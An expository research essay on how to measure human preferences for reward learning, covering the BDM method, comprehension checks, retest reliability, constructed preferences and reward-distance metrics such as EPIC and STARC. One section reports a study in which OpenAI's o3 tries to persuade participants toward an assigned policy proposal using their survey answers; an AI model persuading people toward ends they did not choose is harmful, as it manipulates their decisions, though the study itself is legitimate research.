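Much of the argument concerns the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak (BDM) method, published in 1964, which economists use to measure what an item is worth to a person. A seller names the lowest price she would accept, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the drawn price is at least as high as hers, she sells at the drawn price. Otherwise, she keeps the item. Her price affects whether she sells but not how much she receives if she does, so she does best by naming exactly what the item is worth to her.

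Cason and Plott (2012), in *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition of the BDM Method*, tested the method by giving each participant a card that could be exchanged for $2 in cash. The right answer was therefore $2, but the method did not produce it. Cason and Plott attributed the error to participants misunderstanding the rules. Many seemed to believe they would receive the price they named, as in an ordinary sale.

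This misunderstanding leads to a specific wrong answer. Say the random price can be anything from $0 to $6. A seller who names a price s and expects to receive it believes that her average earnings are

$$s \cdot \frac{6-s}{6} + 2 \cdot \frac{s}{6} = \frac{8s - s^2}{6}$$

The first term is her price times the chance of selling, and the second is the card's $2 value times the chance of keeping it. The total is highest at s = 4, so she asks for $4. An experimenter who didn't know the card's value would conclude that it was worth $4 to her. If the random price could go up to $8, she would ask for $5. She values the card at $2 both times and is wrong about the rules, but her preferences would seem to depend on an irrelevant detail of the procedure.

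She is also unlikely to notice, because under the real rules, with prices up to $6, asking for $4 earns her $3.00 on average, compared with $3.33 for asking for $2.

Cason and Plott (2014) point out that their data had properties that other researchers often cite as evidence of framing, the idea that people's preferences depend on how a choice is presented. They conclude that choices do not deserve "an unqualified interpretation of preference revelation".

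Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019) broadly reproduced the result, then ran four variations of the task. The misunderstanding that explained choices under the BDM method could not explain choices in the closely related variations. So people do make mistakes about the card, but probably not all for the same reason. A comprehension test that checks only for the mistake its designer had in mind can therefore miss others.

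The other dispute concerns the endowment effect, the tendency to value something more because one owns it. In the mug experiments of Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, sellers typically asked for more than twice what buyers would pay. In 2005, Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler tested whether confusion about the procedure could explain this gap. They trained people thoroughly on a version of the BDM method, including paid practice with 14 lotteries, before asking them to buy or sell a mug, and the gap disappeared. In *The Willingness to Pay*, Plott and Zeiler (2011) summarise their result as showing that researchers can make the gap appear or disappear with procedures that control for misunderstanding.

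Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011), in *The Willingness to Pay—Willingness to Accept Gap, the "Endowment Effect"*, raised a serious objection to Plott and Zeiler's 2005 study. The study had also collected prices for the practice lotteries, which showed a persistent gap between buyers and sellers that the published paper left out. Isoni and colleagues repeated the procedure and again found no gap for mugs but a clear gap for lotteries. If the training had cured people's confusion about the pricing rule, one would expect the gap to disappear for both, since the rule was the same. Plott and Zeiler replied that their claim was only about goods such as mugs, and that the lotteries were there for practice. That fairly describes what they set out to test, but it doesn't explain why the lottery gap survived.

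Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, also tried to repeat the 2005 result and failed.

Bartling, Engl and Weber's *Game Form Misconceptions Do Not Explain the Endowment Effect* (2014) has the most useful design here. They used a simpler version of the BDM method, in which participants respond to a list of prices. To find out who understood it, they had participants value something with a known cash value and calculate what their choices would earn. The endowment effect remained strong even among people who made no mistakes on either test. Confusion about the rules may still contribute to the effect in other experiments, but it doesn't seem to be necessary.

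Cason and Plott could identify a mistake because they knew the card was worth $2. Nobody knows what a mug is worth to its owner, so we can't tell from the owner's price alone whether she is confused or attached to it. Bartling and colleagues addressed this problem by adding questions with known answers to a study of unknown values. A preference-learning study can also add such questions, even when the options in most of its other questions are too close for the answer to be obvious.

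Researchers shouldn't treat every strange choice as confusion and try to train it away, though, because practice with feedback can also teach people the experimenter's own rule for choosing. An answer that seems obviously wrong may also point to a problem with the instructions. In one guessing game, two people each choose a number from 0 to 100, and the one closer to two-thirds of the average wins. With only two players, the lower number always wins. If they choose 30 and 60, two-thirds of the average is 30. Choosing zero is therefore never worse than any other choice, yet many people choose something higher. *The control of game form recognition in experiments* attributes this to the instructions and procedures, whereas researchers had previously taken it as a sign that people can't think strategically. When 35 of 85 people who have passed a survey fail the next check, researchers should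 at least ask some of them what they thought they were doing.

### Understanding the objective without caring about it

A participant may know exactly what the van earns and still not choose accordingly, perhaps because she is bored or dislikes watching the van hit roadblocks. Her answers can look much like those of someone who never learned the rules, but the remedies differ because more teaching helps with a misunderstanding but not with boredom.

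Factual questions help distinguish participants who misunderstood the objective from those who understood it but didn't adopt it. Before the comparisons, researchers can ask what the penalty for hitting a roadblock is, or how many extra moves it is worth making to avoid one. It is better to ask about single events than to ask which of two clips earned more, because that question would encourage participants to judge by partial return. If a participant knows the facts but her choices ignore them, she probably hasn't adopted the objective. If she has a fact wrong and her choices fit her mistaken belief, she has adopted a different objective from the one the researchers intended. The researchers can then also score the learner against her version of the objective, to see whether it recovered what she was trying to express.

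The timing of errors can also help distinguish misunderstanding from boredom, since a misunderstanding usually affects answers from the start, while boredom gets worse as the session goes on. Researchers can also offer a random half of the participants a larger bonus. If that half gives better answers than the other, effort was part of the problem; otherwise, misunderstanding is more likely.

The training experiment showed that people can adopt an objective without agreeing with it, so asking participants whether they like the objective is a poor way to find out whether they are pursuing it.

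Scores from practice with feedback are not much better. The researchers checked whether people who followed their rule more closely in the last six practice pairs also did so in the real questions. Everyone in the partial-return group had the same practice score, so no correlation could be calculated. In the regret group, the correlation was −0.14, which is no evidence of a relationship with only ten people. Feedback is good for teaching, but participants who have just been corrected several times are likely to do well on the next few questions whether or not the lesson lasts.

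### Building the checks into a study

For a session of about 50 comparisons, a reasonable procedure would be:

1. Let participants practise with feedback before the real questions, and explain again whatever they get wrong. Ask for amounts and trade-offs as well as rules. Letting people try again is fine, because the aim at this stage is to teach them.
2. Assign people to groups only after they have passed, if the design allows it.
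3. Spread about ten questions with known answers through the session, without feedback. They should have the same answer under every rule the study compares, and between them they should cover each part of the objective. Leave them out of the data used to train or score the learner.
4. Use a pilot study to choose the cut-off, and write it down before collecting the main data.
5. Keep the data of people who fail, and report how many failed in each group.

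The number of check questions makes a large difference. The table assumes, as before, that 30 percent of participants guess and the rest answer each check correctly 90 percent of the time:

| Rule for staying in the study | Adopters kept | Guessers kept | Guessers among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 right out of 1 | 90% | 50% | 19% |
| At least 4 out of 5 | 92% | 19% | 8% |
| At least 8 out of 10 | 93% | 5% | 2% |

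A ten-question check that allows some errors excludes far more guessers than a single question does, and it wrongly excludes slightly fewer participants who are trying. Very obvious questions would work even better, because participants who adopted the objective would answer nearly all of them correctly.

The same answers can provide an estimate of adoption for each person. If people who have fully adopted the objective get 90 percent of the checks right and guessers get 50 percent, then

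$$\text{adoption} = \frac{\text{share right} - 0.5}{0.9 - 0.5}$$

Someone who answers 7 out of 10 check questions correctly has an estimated adoption of 0.5. This estimate is rough, since a pure guesser gets 7 or more right about 17 percent of the time. Researchers can get a more precise estimate by finding the β that best fits all of a person's answers, given the assigned reward. A β near zero suggests guessing. But that estimate depends on the assumed preference model, while the check questions have the same answer under every rule, so it makes sense to report both.

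Researchers should then report the main result twice, once for all participants and once for those who passed. The first shows how the learner performs when this kind of participant is given the objective, and the second comes closer to showing how it performs with people who hold that objective. If one learner outperforms another in both results, the exclusions hardly matter. If it does so only among those who passed, its advantage may depend on unusually consistent answers. This comparison is no longer possible for the experiment that displayed partial return or regret beside each clip, because a data-management error destroyed the records of the excluded participants. The researchers don't know how many there were.

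Plotting the learner's score against each participant's estimated adoption gives more detail than a single cut-off. If scores rise from low to high as adoption increases, the learner probably works and the teaching needs improvement. If scores are low even for people who got every check question right, better instructions are unlikely to help much, and researchers should look at the preference model, the choice of questions or the learning algorithm.

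## Using people's own preferences as the yardstick

When participants answer according to their own preferences, researchers don't have to check whether they have understood and adopted an assigned objective. But researchers do need a measurement of those preferences that is accurate enough to serve as the ground truth. They usually measure the preferences in one way, give the learner information collected in another, and compare the two. For example, the shopkeeper could describe in writing how she likes her deliveries made. The robot would plan from that description, and her taps on a new set of maps would show how well its plans suit her.

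### Choices against written instructions

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, used this design to test whether people communicate their preferences to an AI agent better through past choices or written instructions. Participants were American adults on Prolific. Each participant chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose lotteries for her. She could still see her earlier choices while writing. She also decided whether an agent should receive her choices or her prompt. Finally, she chose from 13 new pairs with a similar structure, and her choices from these pairs served as the truth.

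The researchers ran two Claude Opus 4.5 agents for each person. One agent saw the person's 13 earlier choices and the other saw the person's prompt. The match rate was the share of new choices that an agent predicted correctly. Of the 296 people who finished, the researchers excluded six whose prompts contained no useful information (one had written "select A") and 23 who had pasted text into the prompt, which left 267.

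The payment rule gave participants a reason to be honest at every stage. Each participant received a fixed $5 plus the outcome of one lottery. To pick the lottery, the researchers drew one of four sets of 13 decisions, then one decision from that set. Agents had made the decisions in three of the sets, one based on the participant's choices, one on her prompt, and one on whichever of the two she had picked. A careless prompt could therefore leave her with a lottery she didn't want. The fourth set held her own final choices, where she did best by choosing the lottery she preferred. The incentive was weak, though, because each final choice had only a 1 in 52 chance of being the one drawn.

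Participants did not know that the researchers would grade the agents against their final choices. The researchers asked them to guess the agents' accuracy only after they had made those choices. If participants had known about the grading, they might have followed their own prompts or repeated their earlier pattern to help the agents score well. Some people also answer differently when they know they are training an AI.

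| What the predictor received | Match rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Her own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from her 13 choices | 73% |
| Her 13 choices | 74% |
| Her 13 choices, with a standard economic model of risk instead of an AI | 75% |

An agent can predict many choices just by knowing what most people like, so the prompts added only 6 points to the 65 percent, and the choices added 9. Two choices from the harder questions were enough to do as well as the prompts, whereas two from the easier questions raised the match rate only to 68 percent.

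The participants were poor judges of which agent worked better for them. The choice-based agent was more accurate for 46 percent of them and the prompt-based agent for 28 percent, with ties for the rest. Excluding ties, 56 percent picked the agent that was more accurate for them, which is not significantly better than chance. Asking participants which measurement represents them best is therefore not a reliable way to choose a yardstick.

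Ellis and Huang conclude that people struggle to put their preferences into words. The prompt Claude wrote supports this, since it shows that text can carry nearly all the useful information in the choices. But the comparison also favours choices, because the ground truth was itself a set of choices. Some participants might prefer a smaller prize for certain to an 80 percent chance of a larger one, yet prefer a 20 percent chance of the larger prize to a 25 percent chance of the smaller. The second pair is the first with every chance divided by four, so under the standard theory of rational choice their preference should stay the same.

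Suppose a participant would call this pattern a mistake if someone pointed it out. An agent that learns the pattern from her choices then gets credit for reproducing the mistake, while an agent that follows a sensible prompt loses points for avoiding it. The results fit this possibility. Among people who showed no such patterns, the two agents did about equally well. Each additional pattern lowered the match rate by 4.1 points for the prompt-based agent and 2.6 for the choice-based one. Ellis and Huang suggest instead that people with more of these patterns have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe. To separate the two explanations, researchers could show participants the choices on which the agents disagreed, explain the pattern, and ask which lottery they want.

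### When a survey serves as the truth

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) used a survey to establish what people wanted. In the third experiment, each participant chose one of three policy proposals while another person or OpenAI's o3 model tried to persuade her to choose a particular one. Each proposal affected three things, such as the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them.

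She had already said, on a five-point scale, whether she wanted each of these to increase or decrease. The researchers coded any wish for an increase as +1, any wish for a decrease as −1, and "stayed the same" as 0. They calculated a proposal's value by multiplying each of its effects by the matching weight and adding the results.

Before the conversation, each participant made a first choice from partial information about the proposals. The researchers dropped the trial if this choice was not the best one according to her survey answers. Of 422 trials, 52 were incomplete and 224 failed this check, which left 146. The first choice disagreed with the survey in 61 percent of completed trials. Random choices would disagree with it in 67 percent if each trial had a single best proposal.

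One possible reason is that the coding ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose a participant wants a large increase in safety and smaller increases in speed and trust:

| Proposal | Safety | Speed | Trust | Value with equal weights | Value if safety counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | up | down | same | 0 | 1 |
| B | down | up | up | 1 | 0 |

She sensibly chooses A, but the researchers' value function favours B, so they would drop her trial.

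Most of the disagreement probably arose because participants found it hard to work out which proposal was best, not because of the survey. In the second experiment, the researchers assigned the values and offered participants $1 for a correct final choice, but 182 of the 366 completed trials (50 percent) still failed the same check. The comparison is rough because the two experiments had different participants, but it suggests that the survey added only about 11 percentage points of disagreement. Any study that uses a survey as its yardstick could include an assigned-value group to estimate how much disagreement the survey adds.

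Dropping the mismatches also guarantees that the survey agrees with the first choices that remain. With these exclusions, o3 persuaded significantly more people when it could see their survey answers, and seeing them helped o3 significantly more than it helped human persuaders. Neither result was significant when the researchers relaxed the exclusions, but o3's advantage over human persuaders who could also see the answers held up either way.

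A survey can also describe preferences in terms that don't correspond to what the learner measures. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined this with PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Its participants rated how important various chatbot qualities were to them, then talked to several chatbots and scored their replies. The analysis covered 1,396 people and 29,347 responses.

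For each of seven qualities, the researchers computed a matching feature of the text. For "factual and informative", they counted numbers and capitalised words. If this count measured the same quality as the survey, people who said they cared more about facts should have favoured replies with a higher count more strongly than other people did. Averaged over the seven qualities, this effect was 0.09 points on a 100-point scale, with a standard error of 0.08, so it could easily be zero. Length, which was not in the survey, was the feature most strongly associated with ratings. A reply that was one standard deviation longer than the alternatives scored 5.6 points higher.

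The count of numbers and capitalised words had almost no relation to how factual participants found a reply, so it was a poor measure of factuality, and this result doesn't show that people are ignorant of their own priorities. When Chen and colleagues replaced the text features with other participants' perceptions of each chatbot, people who valued a quality gave relatively higher ratings to chatbots that others saw as strong on it, with an average effect of 0.93 points.

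A learner that had correctly recovered the reward for length would still appear to fail if researchers scored it against this survey. A survey for such a learner should ask about length, because more concrete statements are a better match. For example, participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings.

The median PRISM participant had six conversations, which may be too few to create an individual yardstick even with perfect questions. When Chen and colleagues estimated each person's feature weights from two random halves of that person's conversations, the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.02 on average. People did differ in stable ways, but the estimates for any one person were too noisy to show it.

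### The ceiling set by inconsistency

People also contradict themselves when they answer the same question twice. As with guessing, this keeps even a perfect learner's score below 100 percent.

Suppose every question has two options, and a participant expresses her true preference with probability p. If her errors are independent, she gives the same answer twice when she is right both times or wrong both times. Retest agreement, the share of questions she answers the same way when asked again, is therefore

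$$A = p^2 + (1-p)^2 \quad\text{so}\quad p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

With agreement of 82 percent, p is 0.9. Now suppose a learner is right about her true preferences with probability q, independently of her errors. Its prediction matches her answer when both are right or both are wrong, so the match rate is

$$M = qp + (1-q)(1-p) \quad\text{so}\quad q = \frac{M - (1-p)}{2p - 1}$$

If the learner matches 74 percent of her answers, it is right about 80 percent of her true preferences: (0.74 − 0.10)/0.80 = 0.80. That figure would apply to Ellis and Huang's choice-based agent only if their participants had a retest agreement of 82 percent. Their final questions resembled the earlier ones without repeating them exactly, so the experiment doesn't show what the agreement was. The answer depends on it a good deal:

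| Retest agreement | Highest possible match rate (p) | True preferences correct, if the match rate is 74% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 97% | 75% |
| 90% | 95% | 77% |
| 82% | 90% | 80% |
| 74% | 85% | 85% |
| 68% | 80% | 90% |

A learner can predict people's answers more reliably than people repeat them. Even a perfect prediction of someone's preference matches their answer only when that answer is right, which happens with probability p, so p is the highest accuracy a learner can reach. Retest agreement is lower than p because an error in either of the two answers can make them disagree.

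The last row of the table is realistic for judgements of chatbots. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of replies to their own earlier queries, where one reply in each pair used personal information about them. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later and preferred the same reply 68 percent of the time. Agreement was 74 percent when they had first called one reply much better and 59 percent when they had called it slightly better.

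The researchers therefore tested their learner only on the strong preferences, where it was 72.8 percent accurate. The formula implies that it predicted about 83 percent of true preferences correctly. But with only 46 repeated comparisons of this kind, the plausible range is from just under 80 percent to nearly 100. A thousand repeats from enough different people would narrow the uncertainty in the agreement rate to about three percentage points either way.

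### Where the formula fails

The formula is a simple case of true and error theory (Birnbaum and Bahra, 2012, *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*). Birnbaum traces such models to a 1971 paper by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who wanted a clear null hypothesis for studying contradictions between two ways of evaluating lotteries.

People's error rates vary with the question, so the assumption of a constant error rate is wrong. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeatedly asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In their second study, people gave their usual answer at least 99 percent of the time when nearly everyone agreed on the patient, but 86 to 88 percent of the time in controversial cases. These figures are closer to p, the chance that a person gives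 her usual answer, than to retest agreement, the chance that she gives the same answer twice. Someone who gives her usual answer 86 percent of the time will give the same answer twice about 76 percent of the time.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, found the same pattern in 404 people, who changed their answers about 6 to 20 percent of the time, more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. Pooling easy and hard questions can overstate a learner's accuracy. Suppose people answer half the questions without error and the other half with p = 0.8. A learner that is right about every easy preference and 70 percent of the hard ones is right about 85 percent overall, but the pooled formula gives 88 percent. It is better to calculate accuracy separately for each level of difficulty.

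People may also change their minds. Birnbaum and Bahra's theory assumes that true preferences stay fixed within a block of questions but may differ between blocks. A researcher can therefore ask each question twice in one session and again in a later one. If agreement is 90 percent within a session and 82 percent between sessions, the extra disagreement implies that 10 percent of true preferences changed:

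$$0.82 = 0.9 \times 0.90 + 0.1 \times 0.10$$

*Testing Transitivity* reports evidence that 14 participants changed their true preferences over time. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session's choices and found that the models' predictions agreed less as the time between sessions grew. Some people came to rely on fewer facts about the patients, while others varied without a clear pattern.

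People who are asked the same question twice in one session may remember their first answer and repeat it. This raises agreement, so participants seem more reliable than they are, and the learner is underrated. Boerstler and colleagues tried to prevent this by swapping the patients' positions on the screen and shuffling the order of their features.

The formula also counts a person's consistent errors, such as the shopkeeper's taps on the straighter line, as her true preferences.

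Some people even vary their answers knowingly. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2017) asked participants the same lottery question several times in a row and told them about the repetition. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, also by Agranov and Ortoleva, reports that 71 percent still changed their answer. Forgetting can't explain this, and carelessness seems unlikely to explain it in so many people. Some may have been nearly indifferent between the options or wanted a mixture of them. Four of the five hard questions in the first part of Ellis and Huang's experiment came from the 2017 study, so some of their participants may have had no single true answer for an agent to find.

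### Comparing predictions with a person's second answers

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, used retest agreement as a benchmark for AI simulations of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked to each person for about two hours, and participants also completed surveys and played games for money. A language model then predicted their answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a widely used survey of American attitudes, without seeing the answers to those questions. Two weeks later, the participants answered again. The current version of the paper, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, gives these results:

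| Prediction | Share matching the person's first answers |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35.0% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| AI given demographics | 60.4% |
| AI given the interview | 69.4% |
| AI given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person herself, two weeks later | 79.5% |

One way to summarise such results is to divide a simulation's accuracy by the retest figure, which gives 92 percent for the best simulation here. Giving everyone the most common answer would score 75 percent on the same scale and requires no knowledge of the individual. Measuring progress from that baseline is more informative, and the best simulation covers 67 percent of the distance from it to the retest figure.

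Even this overstates the progress, because a predictor can match people's answers more often than they match their own on a retest. If errors are independent and equally likely on every question, retest agreement of 79.5 percent implies that a perfect predictor would match 88 or 89 percent of answers. The best simulation covers a little under half the distance to that.

For answers on an ordered scale, Park and colleagues used Spearman's correction, a standard adjustment that divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measurements' reliabilities. This raised the correlation between the best simulation and the participants from 0.64 to 0.74. The correction has the same purpose as the formula for q, and the same weakness if a person's errors repeat.

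The simulations did worse in the games for money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulation with the most information had an average error of 0.29, compared with 0.28 for simply predicting the sample's average choice. People's choices differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. An interview and a survey can reveal a lot about someone's opinions and still predict poorly what she does with money.

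*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) repeated 88 questions with 2,058 people and reports a retest accuracy of 81.72 percent. This figure shouldn't go into the formula, because the measure gives partial credit for near misses, such as 75 percent for an answer one step off on a five-point scale. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), simulations built from this dataset reached 71.7 percent, or about 87.7 percent of the retest benchmark, but reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects in the evaluation. The paper argues that such scores don't show how much human data the simulations can replace.

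The time between tests matters too. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) uses some retests taken ten days apart and others two years apart. It treats human agreement as a lower bound on reliability, because some people will really have changed their opinions. Dividing a simulation's score by agreement over two years therefore makes the simulation look better than dividing by agreement over two weeks. A good interval is short enough that few people will have changed their minds but long enough that they won't remember their answers.

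### Preferences that form when someone asks

All of these methods assume that a preference existed before the question was asked. Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct preferences as they answer, using whatever considerations come to mind. His earlier work with Lichtenstein documented preference reversals, in which people's preference between two lotteries changed depending on how the question was asked. If people construct both answers in response to the questions, neither is obviously their true preference.

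*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies this argument to the human ratings used to train chatbots. It also draws on Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people gave nearly random answers to the same political questions months apart, apparently because they had no opinion to report. In the PRISM dataset, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The greetings offer almost nothing to have a preference about. The answer about West could seem balanced or evasive, so its rating may depend on which the reader notices.

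These examples don't show that most ratings lack a real preference behind them. Ghafouri and colleagues compared 683 pairs of very similar items rated by the same person, and in about 80 percent the two ratings differed by less than 15 points out of 100. They attribute 57 percent of cases to a lack of any real preference, but that percentage covers only 44 cases, which they selected because the ratings conflicted. They also accept that many judgements, especially between a clearly better reply and a clearly worse one, probably reflect stable preferences.

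Defenders of the usual approach can reply that variable answers are still informative. If someone chooses A over B in 75 percent of contexts, she has a weak preference for A, and a learner can represent that as a probability. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right way to treat constructed preferences. They object to it when the person has no preference, or when her answers vary with something the learner should ignore, such as the wording or the order of the options. The van experiments showed that wording can change answers even when the reward stays the same.

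On the probability view, the truth is how often a person would choose each option, so no single answer can serve as the yardstick. Researchers should repeat at least some questions and score the probabilities that the learner predicts. Repetition alone can't settle whether this view is right, because different kinds of preference can produce the same pattern of answers. If a person picks A 75 percent of the time, two of her answers to the same question are expected to match 62.5 percent of the time, whether she always prefers A but sometimes makes errors or only leans weakly towards it.

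Even if a question helps form a person's preference, her answer can still accurately show what she chooses when asked in that way. That is enough to test whether an app can predict the shopkeeper's next tap on the maps it normally shows her. To claim more, researchers should check that her preference stays the same when she sees a different map or reads a description of the routes. If it changes, they can report a separate score for each format. They should leave out of the score any question on which she has no preference, such as the one about the greeting, because it has no correct answer for the learner to predict.

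When a person's answers conflict over time, Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI system should follow the earlier preference, the later one, an average or neither. The later answer deserves more weight if it came from reflection than if it came from fatigue. Researchers could show participants both answers and ask which one they stand by and why. *PRISM-X* (2026) did something similar. It showed 530 PRISM participants what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, asked whether it still represented their preferences, and let them revise it. This is a good way to find out what people endorse, but it doesn't test whether they would give the same answer again unprompted, because seeing an old answer makes it easier to agree with it.

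## Scoring what was learned against the known truth

When researchers assign a person's reward function, they can compare the learned reward with the true one directly, or let a robot act on the learned reward and measure how much true reward it earns. These two methods can give very different assessments of the same learner. Surveys and held-out choices only let researchers check whether a learner predicts what a person says or picks.

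### Comparing the weights

If both rewards are weighted sums of the same features, the simplest comparison is the angle between the two lists of weights. Its cosine, which robotics papers often call alignment, is

$$\cos(\hat w, w) = \frac{\hat w \cdot w}{\lVert \hat w \rVert \, \lVert w \rVert}$$

where w is the true list and ŵ the learned one. A score of 1 means that the lists are proportional, and −1 means that they are exactly opposite.

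The true weights in the navigation task of *CRED* were −1 for length, −0.1 for paved paths, −2 for grass, −5 for asphalt and −0.1 for concrete. Suppose a learner has picked up only "avoid asphalt", so that its weights are zero for everything else. Its score is

$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{1^2 + 0.1^2 + 2^2 + 5^2 + 0.1^2}} = \frac{5}{5.48} = 0.91$$

That sounds close to perfect, but a robot with these weights is indifferent between a route of 300 metres and one of 3 kilometres.

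*CRED* reports the correlation between true and learned rewards instead of a cosine. The two are equal if the features are uncorrelated and have the same spread across the routes being compared. The researchers computed the correlation on a grid of feature values, with ranges taken from sampled routes. A full grid makes the features uncorrelated, but their spreads may still differ. If length varied three times as much as the other features, the asphalt-only learner would score 0.81. On real streets the features are also correlated, since a route's length is the sum of the distances on its surfaces. If those four distances varied independently and equally, the learner would score 0.87. A reported correlation is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the routes used to compute it.

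### Differences that do not change behaviour

Many learners represent the reward with a neural network, which has no short list of weights to compare. Subtracting the true reward from the learned one at every step is a poor substitute. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, point out that two rewards can be far apart by this measure and still rank every policy (a rule for choosing actions) in the same order, as when one is 1,000 times the other. Two rewards can also be nearly equal at every step and rank policies in opposite orders, if one is a tiny positive multiple of some reward and the other is a tiny negative multiple of it.

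Within a given environment, two rewards rank all policies identically exactly when they differ only by some combination of these changes:

- Scaling: multiplying every reward by the same positive number.
- Potential shaping: adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each step from situation s to situation s′. Φ gives every situation a number, and γ is the discount, which sets how much the next step counts relative to this one.
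- Redistribution: moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward.

Suppose shaping gives the shopkeeper's robot a point for every metre it gets closer to the customer and takes one away for every metre it moves away. With no discounting (γ = 1), every route from the shop to the customer collects the same total bonus, so the best route stays the same, even though the rewards for single steps may look completely different.

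Adding a constant to the reward at every step is harmless if the steps go on forever, but not if the reward stops on arrival, as in the earlier case of the robot that earns more by never arriving. To detect this problem, the comparison has to include what the robot earns after it arrives.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, designed a distance called EPIC that ignores scaling and shaping. It first puts each reward into a standard form:

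$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here a is the action, and the capital letters A, S and S′ stand for actions and situations drawn at random. The added terms cancel whatever shaping the reward contains. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms and converts it to a distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

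The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits how much true reward a robot loses by optimising the learned reward, as long as the steps in the comparison cover what the robot will do.

That condition made a large difference in a maze task that included Mirage, a reward built to be correct everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gave a higher reward than the real goal did. Measured on the steps of a randomly moving agent, Mirage was 0.017 from the true reward, while a reward learned from simulated comparisons was 0.069 away. But agents trained on Mirage earned −30.4 on average, compared with −5.6 for the learned reward and −5.2 for the true one. Measuring on a mix of random and expert movement exposed the problem by raising Mirage's distance to 0.397.

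Covering more steps can make a comparison less reliable. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) notes that EPIC evaluates a learned reward outside its training data, where its values may be inaccurate. The STARC distances of Skalse and colleagues take account of how the environment responds to actions, and a small STARC distance is provably both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. Over 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with actual loss was 0.856 for a STARC distance and 0.778 for EPIC. Estimates in larger environments are rougher. In a simulated reaching task, the estimated distance between two equivalent rewards was 0.90 when it should have been 0, and between two opposite rewards it was 1.71. Such estimates can be used to rank learners but are of little use for judging a single learner on its own.

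For a human study with a few known features, the cosine is good enough if the researchers also report the features' ranges. EPIC and its successors are worth the extra effort when the learned reward is a neural network.

### Scoring the behaviour

The alternative is to score what the robot does. If J is the average true return of a policy, then

$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{J(\text{learned}) - J(\text{random})}{J(\text{optimal}) - J(\text{random})}$$

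Random behaviour scores 0 and optimal behaviour scores 1. A policy worse than random scores below 0. The regret of a learned policy is J(optimal) − J(learned), which is how much less true reward it gets than the optimal policy.

Here is how the asphalt-only learner does on three maps, each with two routes. Random behaviour means picking either route with equal probability.

| First route (true return) | Second route (true return) | Learner's choice | Normalised return |
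|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m of asphalt (−600) | 150 m of grass (−450) | Grass | 1 |
| 100 m of asphalt (−600) | 300 m of grass (−900) | Grass | −1 |
| 300 m of concrete (−330) | 1,200 m of concrete (−1,320) | Either | 0 on average |

A behaviour score depends on the maps as well as the learner. With a cosine of 0.91, the learner does no better than chance on these maps, but it would be perfect on maps where the asphalt route is always much worse.

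The score also depends on the formula, which varies between papers. Some divide the learned policy's return by the best return, and invert the fraction when returns are negative. On the second map, a policy that takes the worse of the two routes scores 600/900, or 0.67.

### Why neither kind of score is enough

In *Do we use the Right Measure?* (2023), Wilde and Alonso-Mora of Delft University of Technology examined both families of score and found that each can be misleading. In their example, a robot drives along curved paths, and the user cares equally about a short path and a smooth one, with a weight of 0.5 on each. Learner A estimates the weights as 0.4 and 0.6, and learner B estimates them as 0.6 and 0.4.

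| | Alignment | Regret in the first scene | Regret in the second scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner A | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Learner B | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0 |

A and B have the same alignment, although B's path in the first scene is clearly worse. A has lower regret in that scene, but the order reverses when the goal moves.

They also prove two worst-case results. If the alignment is even slightly below 1, there is no limit on how much true reward the robot can lose. However well a robot does in a training scene, there are test scenes where it earns almost none of the available reward.

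A small example reproduces the first result. Suppose the true weights on length and risk are −0.5 each, and the learner estimates −0.51 and −0.49, for an alignment of 0.9998. One route has 1,000 extra units of risk, and the other has 990 extra units of length. These extras lower the true reward by 500 and 495, but the learner computes 490 and 504.9, so it takes the riskier route and loses 5. If the extra amounts are a thousand times larger, it loses 5,000. This example doesn't contradict the guarantee for STARC distances, because a STARC distance is defined for a particular environment. In an environment with only these two routes, the true and learned rewards rank the routes in opposite orders, so the STARC distance between them is large.

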